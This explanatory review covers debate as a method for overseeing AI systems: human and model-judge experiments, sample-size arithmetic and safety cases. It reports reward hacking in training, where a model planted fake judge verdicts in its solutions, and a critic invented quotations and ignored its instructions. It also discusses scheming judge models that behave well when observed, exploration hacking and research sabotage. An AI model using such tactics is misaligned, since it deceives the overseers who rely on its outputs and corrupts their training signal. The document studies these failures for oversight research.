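Human experiments may underestimate debate, because honest people often miss their best evidence and exact copies of a model would make real cross-examination possible. But a dishonest model can also search for arguments, and may find lies that no person would think of. The direction of the bias depends on whether the honest or the dishonest side gains more from these abilities.

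The evidence from models is mixed. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that judges became much less accurate when the dishonest debater was stronger than the honest one. When both sides improved together, accuracy showed no clear trend. In the 2024 Google DeepMind experiments, stronger debaters made judges modestly more accurate. Human debaters' limits probably make debate look somewhat worse than it is for questions that a quotation can settle. For questions like the 2019 physics puzzles, nobody knows whether honest or dishonest debaters would gain more from greater ability.

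### Little pressure on the judge

Human debaters had weeks at most to learn what persuaded their judges, while training rewards a model for whatever wins over many thousands of verdicts. If one in 100 of a liar's arguments exploits a weakness in the judge, a liar who writes a single argument will succeed 1 per cent of the time. A liar who can test arguments on an accurate copy of the judge has an 18 per cent chance of finding one that works in 20 tries, and a 95 per cent chance in 300.

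Testing judges against people who have hardly practised therefore makes oversight look safer than it would be. Training the judges too could offset some of this. In Anthropic's 2023 experiments, training a model judge alongside the debaters raised its accuracy from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 per cent. But this training used the correct answers, which developers would not have for the questions that most need oversight.

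### Questions with known answers

Experimenters need questions with agreed answers to check whether the judge was right. Such questions usually have evidence that settles them, which helps an honest debater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect sound reasoning to be much harder to distinguish from persuasive or flattering arguments when there is no objective answer. This difference, too, probably makes oversight look better in experiments than it would be with superhuman systems.

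Answer keys can also have the opposite effect. A solution that contains a mistake may still reach the right final answer, so a judge who is scored only on final answers has to solve the problem independently even after finding a mistake. In real use, finding the mistake might be enough. Experimenters also tend to pick questions that mislead people, and these may be harder to judge than the typical question in training.

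### Models in the judge's seat

A human study usually collects a few hundred verdicts, far fewer than a training run needs, so researchers have used weaker language models as judges instead of people. The 2024 Google DeepMind study was the largest early attempt, with nine tasks, 128 questions per task and about five million model calls. The debaters were all Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from a small open model to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

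Debate beat consultancy on every task, though the researchers thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline. They also suspected that the judge models were unprepared to weigh a debate because developers had trained them to answer questions directly. The researchers suggested training models to judge debates and running human studies for comparison. The models are now obsolete, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

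A model judge can also be gullible in ways that people are not. Michael recalled that the judge in one earlier study agreed with a lone consultant about 90 per cent of the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an unmodified GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72 per cent of the time, before the consultant was trained to persuade. The researchers retrained the judge on human verdicts from the two main story experiments, which made it more accurate and its confidence more reliable. Training the debaters to win then raised this judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training consultants to persuade the judge brought no similar improvement.

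Verdicts from human experiments can therefore help build a better model judge. But a model that has learned how people judge quotations from stories may not predict how they judge mathematics or research plans. Carro and colleagues' human judges improved after debates, but most of their model judges did not. The researchers think this may be partly because their debaters and the commercial model judges were close in ability. Results with model judges are thus weak evidence of how well people would do.

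For training, the comparison with people may matter less than it seems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to judge the training of the next ones, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), too many for a person to judge quickly. They expect people to design the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules. If so, a model will do the judging, and human studies should test whether auditors notice when a debater has fooled that model.

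### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tested debate with a judge model weaker than the debaters. One model, the proposer, gave a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A copy of that model, the critic, then argued for or against the solution. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the judge saw arguments only from the proposer. The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles.

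The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions. They also read samples of the transcripts to see how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
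| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what it had read. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, and further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

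In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and debate then helped in five of eight pairings. However, they think that much of the benefit came from judges "rubber stamping" a better critic. In the strongest Qwen pair, the judge identified 88 per cent of cases correctly when the critic was right, but 47 per cent when it was wrong. People who checked GPT-4's answers also often accepted its mistakes.

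Julian Michael objected in the comments that macro-F1 might favour debate, because judges in consultancy tend to agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy had also risen, by about 11 points on the puzzles and 7.6 on code with the stronger Qwen pair. In mathematics, the gains were between 1.5 and 5 points, and the smallest was not significant. Michael also objected that a critic who may agree is closer to a grading aid than to an opponent in a debate, which seems right. The critic had no incentive to deceive, so these results show when a judge benefits from honest help but reveal little about whether a judge can resist a skilled liar.

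### What training does to the judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class for long enough to see it exploit its judge. The model played Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played Bob, who criticised Alice's solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each attempt. If six votes went to Alice, she scored 0.75 and Bob scored 0.25.

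The researchers used the answer key to measure accuracy and, in a separate run, to show what training could achieve with perfect feedback.

| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points (45 per cent) between judge-only training and the answer key. The difference was larger later in training, when Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob but fell without him, even though her reward kept rising. This matters because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

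Without an opponent, Alice learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A person would probably notice a fake verdict in the middle of a solution, so this trick is weak evidence of how models would fool people. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a model training without an opponent learned to fool the judge in every setup they tried, which is more worrying.

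Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limiting him to 150 words prevented this, though he still used bold type and capital letters to demand that the judge reject the solution. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but training for reward overrode that instruction. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's work, and the judge often believed him.

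Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to hack the judge, winning approval without being right, unless the rules restrict them. One such rule is a word limit, but it can keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Barnes and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2019, when a 250-character limit made honest debaters' statements ambiguous.

Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

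The proposer's solutions can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because training compares one attempt with another. Suppose four in five solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge is correct 84 per cent of the time. If the critic's bluster lowers these rates to 35 and 5 per cent, the judge is correct only 47 per cent of the time. But a right solution is still 30 points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so training still rewards the proposer for being right.

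This makes human experiments harder to interpret, because they usually measure how often the judge is right, while a developer cares more about what a model learns from the verdicts. A judge who is harsh on everyone can still provide a useful reward. If the model can easily exploit the judge's remaining mistakes, the reward can be harmful even when average accuracy is high.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used a cheaper way to test a judge against stronger arguments. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if each side submitted the best of several attempts. Generating the arguments cost about 500 dollars per question, so they used only 28 questions.

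Choosing the solutions that the judge liked best improved accuracy on logic puzzles by about 20 points. On programming and formal mathematics, the judge's approval rose but accuracy fell. Adding a critic counteracted this. Also choosing the critic's best attempts made almost no difference, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having a critic at all. But choosing among ready-made arguments cannot reveal tricks that a model would learn by training across many questions. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

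Training also does not always get far enough to test these ideas. Small models learned almost nothing from prover-estimator debate, for example.

### Do failures carry over better than successes?

Irving and Askell trusted failures in human experiments more than successes, and Yudkowsky's argument supports this view. The differences described above also support it, since most of them make oversight look better than it would be with superhuman systems. But some failures might disappear with better debaters.

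In several of the debates at New York University, the honest debater lost after overlooking useful evidence. These results may not carry over to superhuman systems. A model can read the whole story many times and compare every relevant passage, so it should miss less. The same may be true of some physics debates from 2019, because Barnes later suspected that her honest debaters had used the wrong tactics.

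Bowman and colleagues found that participants working with a chat assistant did better than either did alone, but training the assistant might undo this advantage. Participants looked for contradictions in the assistant's answers and asked it for quotations, and it had not been trained to pass these checks. If a developer had rewarded it for winning the participants' approval, it could have learned to repeat the same wrong answer every time and to choose real quotations that seemed to support it.

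The cause of a result is therefore a better guide to whether it will carry over than its success or failure. If a judge misreads an ambiguous claim or believes whoever sounds more confident, stronger debaters will not fix the problem, and a dishonest one may learn to exploit it. If a debater runs out of time or misses a sentence, a model may do better than a person. Obfuscated arguments could persist with stronger debaters or become easier to refute. No known method would let a stronger debater factor a large enough number, but it might quickly find the flaw in an argument about icebergs.

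A successful experiment is more convincing if the liars had a real chance to improve. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by matching each player against earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both players improved at first, but neither clearly improved after about 40 per cent of training. Experimenters could test people similarly by keeping the same judges, letting the liars study past verdicts, and continuing until the liars' success rate stopped rising. This would still not test lies that only a machine could find.

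### Human tests that can now use a real ability gap

Researchers hid texts from judges partly because early language models did not reason better than people. Models now outperform most people at competition mathematics, programming and many specialist exams, so a judge can see everything the debaters see and still need their help. Several tests that were impractical in 2019 are now possible.

- **Mathematics:** Researchers could show people Alice's solutions from early and late in training, with and without Bob's criticism. This would reveal whether arguments that fool a model judge also fool people, and it would need hundreds of human verdicts instead of the huge number used in training.
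- **Programming:** Working programmers could judge solutions that are too difficult for them to write, with a hidden set of tests as the answer key. Researchers could compare a critic with open consultancy and record whether the programmers checked its objections or just accepted them.
- **Physics:** Models could debate new puzzles in the style of the 2019 questions. Researchers could question saved copies of the debaters, as cross-examination requires, and give other models and physicists plenty of time to look for the flaws in any obfuscated arguments.
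- **Formal proofs:** Debaters could argue about whether a proof is valid, and a program that checks proofs could provide the answer. Experimenters could then use questions that no available expert can settle.

These tests would replace an information gap with an ability gap, but they all need questions with known answers, so they would not cover value judgements or research strategy. A model can also be far better than a judge at mathematics without being unusually good at predicting what will persuade that judge. Yudkowsky was particularly worried about systems that model human psychology in detail, and a mathematics test may not involve that ability.

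It is also hard to get a model to lie persistently. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the model Alice to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but training on the judge's verdicts soon led it back to solving the problems correctly, apparently because that was an easier way to win. A test of resistance to lies would have to reward the model specifically for getting false answers accepted, as the experiments with assigned answers do.

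### How many debates a claim needs

If judges reach the right verdict in 18 of 20 debates, their measured accuracy is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 68 to 99 per cent.

A claim that a scheme almost never fails needs many more debates. If the failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent debates would be

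0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

About 300 debates without a failure are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If one debate fails, the researchers need about 470 in total to make the same claim.

Comparing two schemes also takes more data than most human studies have collected. Suppose judges are right 84 per cent of the time after debate and 74 per cent after consultancy, as they were in the New York study. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual threshold of significance, each condition needs about

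(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.10² ≈ 256

verdicts. A slightly more careful formula gives about 260, well above what the study had in either condition.

These figures are too low when experimenters reuse questions. If 300 debates cover 30 questions, with ten debates each, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 debates provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. Observing no failures would then rule out failure rates above roughly 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Adding new questions would help more than repeating the old ones.

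Larger samples cannot make up for weak opponents. Even if judges reached the right answer in 300 out of 300 debates against liars who each tried one argument, the true failure rate could still be just under 1 per cent. A model that could privately test hundreds of arguments on a copy of the judge might find the rare ones that succeed and use them to win reliably.

### What human evidence could add to a safety case

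In 2025 Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at UK AISI worked out how evidence about debate might fit into an argument that a particular AI system is safe. Their example is a slightly superhuman agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, which the company resets after each task. Their argument rests on four main claims. The last two columns of the table below roughly separate what human experiments could contribute from what would have to come from elsewhere.

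| Claim | What human experiments could contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | Very little | Evidence that the agent is not holding back winning strategies |
| Playing well means giving mostly correct answers | Error rates for human judges, and examples of arguments that mislead them | A proof that the protocol works, and evidence that its arguments are stable |
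| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Fresh checks on judges as the agent's work changes | Continued training on the agent's real work |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Tests of whether reviewers notice sabotaged research | Analysis of possible attacks, and secure isolation |

Human evidence matters most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues ask separately whether human judges have only limited systematic error and whether a model that imitates those judges adds only limited error of its own. Trial debates provide direct evidence on the first question. For the second, comparing the model's verdicts with people's could reveal ordinary mistakes in the imitation, but a scheming judge model might behave well during the comparison and misrepresent human judgement later. The researchers therefore propose testing whether the model is capable of such deception.

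They also list three ways in which trial debates could fail to support the claim about people. Results from mathematics may not carry over to questions without checkable answers. Researchers who look for known biases may miss unknown ones. And nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. An upper limit of 1 per cent allows about 100 mistakes in 10,000 actions, so whether that limit is low enough depends on how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research.

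Debates between people can hardly test other parts of the argument. One concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training will not reinforce them. For example, it might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it. A human debater who holds back an argument shows that this is possible, but not whether a particular model is doing it. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee against exploration hacking a major gap, and expect closing it to require new methods for examining a model's internal workings.

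Human experiments could help with obfuscated arguments and stability, though they could not settle either question. The sketch requires a proof that the debate protocol gives the same answers as an impossibly expensive check of every argument and counterargument. People who manage to build an obfuscated argument can show that one of the proof's assumptions is wrong, but failed attempts do not prove that the protocol works. Experts could also report how often they can find stable arguments for important research questions. The sketch leaves the space for evidence about stability blank.

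The iceberg debate is also relevant to a weakness that the sketch acknowledges. Unlike cross-examination, prover-estimator debate does not stop a debater from using a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol will combine the two methods, and a trial with human judges could test whether the combination works on arguments in ordinary language.

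They conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas much of the work on AI uses one to justify a system after development. A developer following the engineers' practice would test debate rules on human judges while designing them, and repeat the tests whenever training produced a stronger debater.
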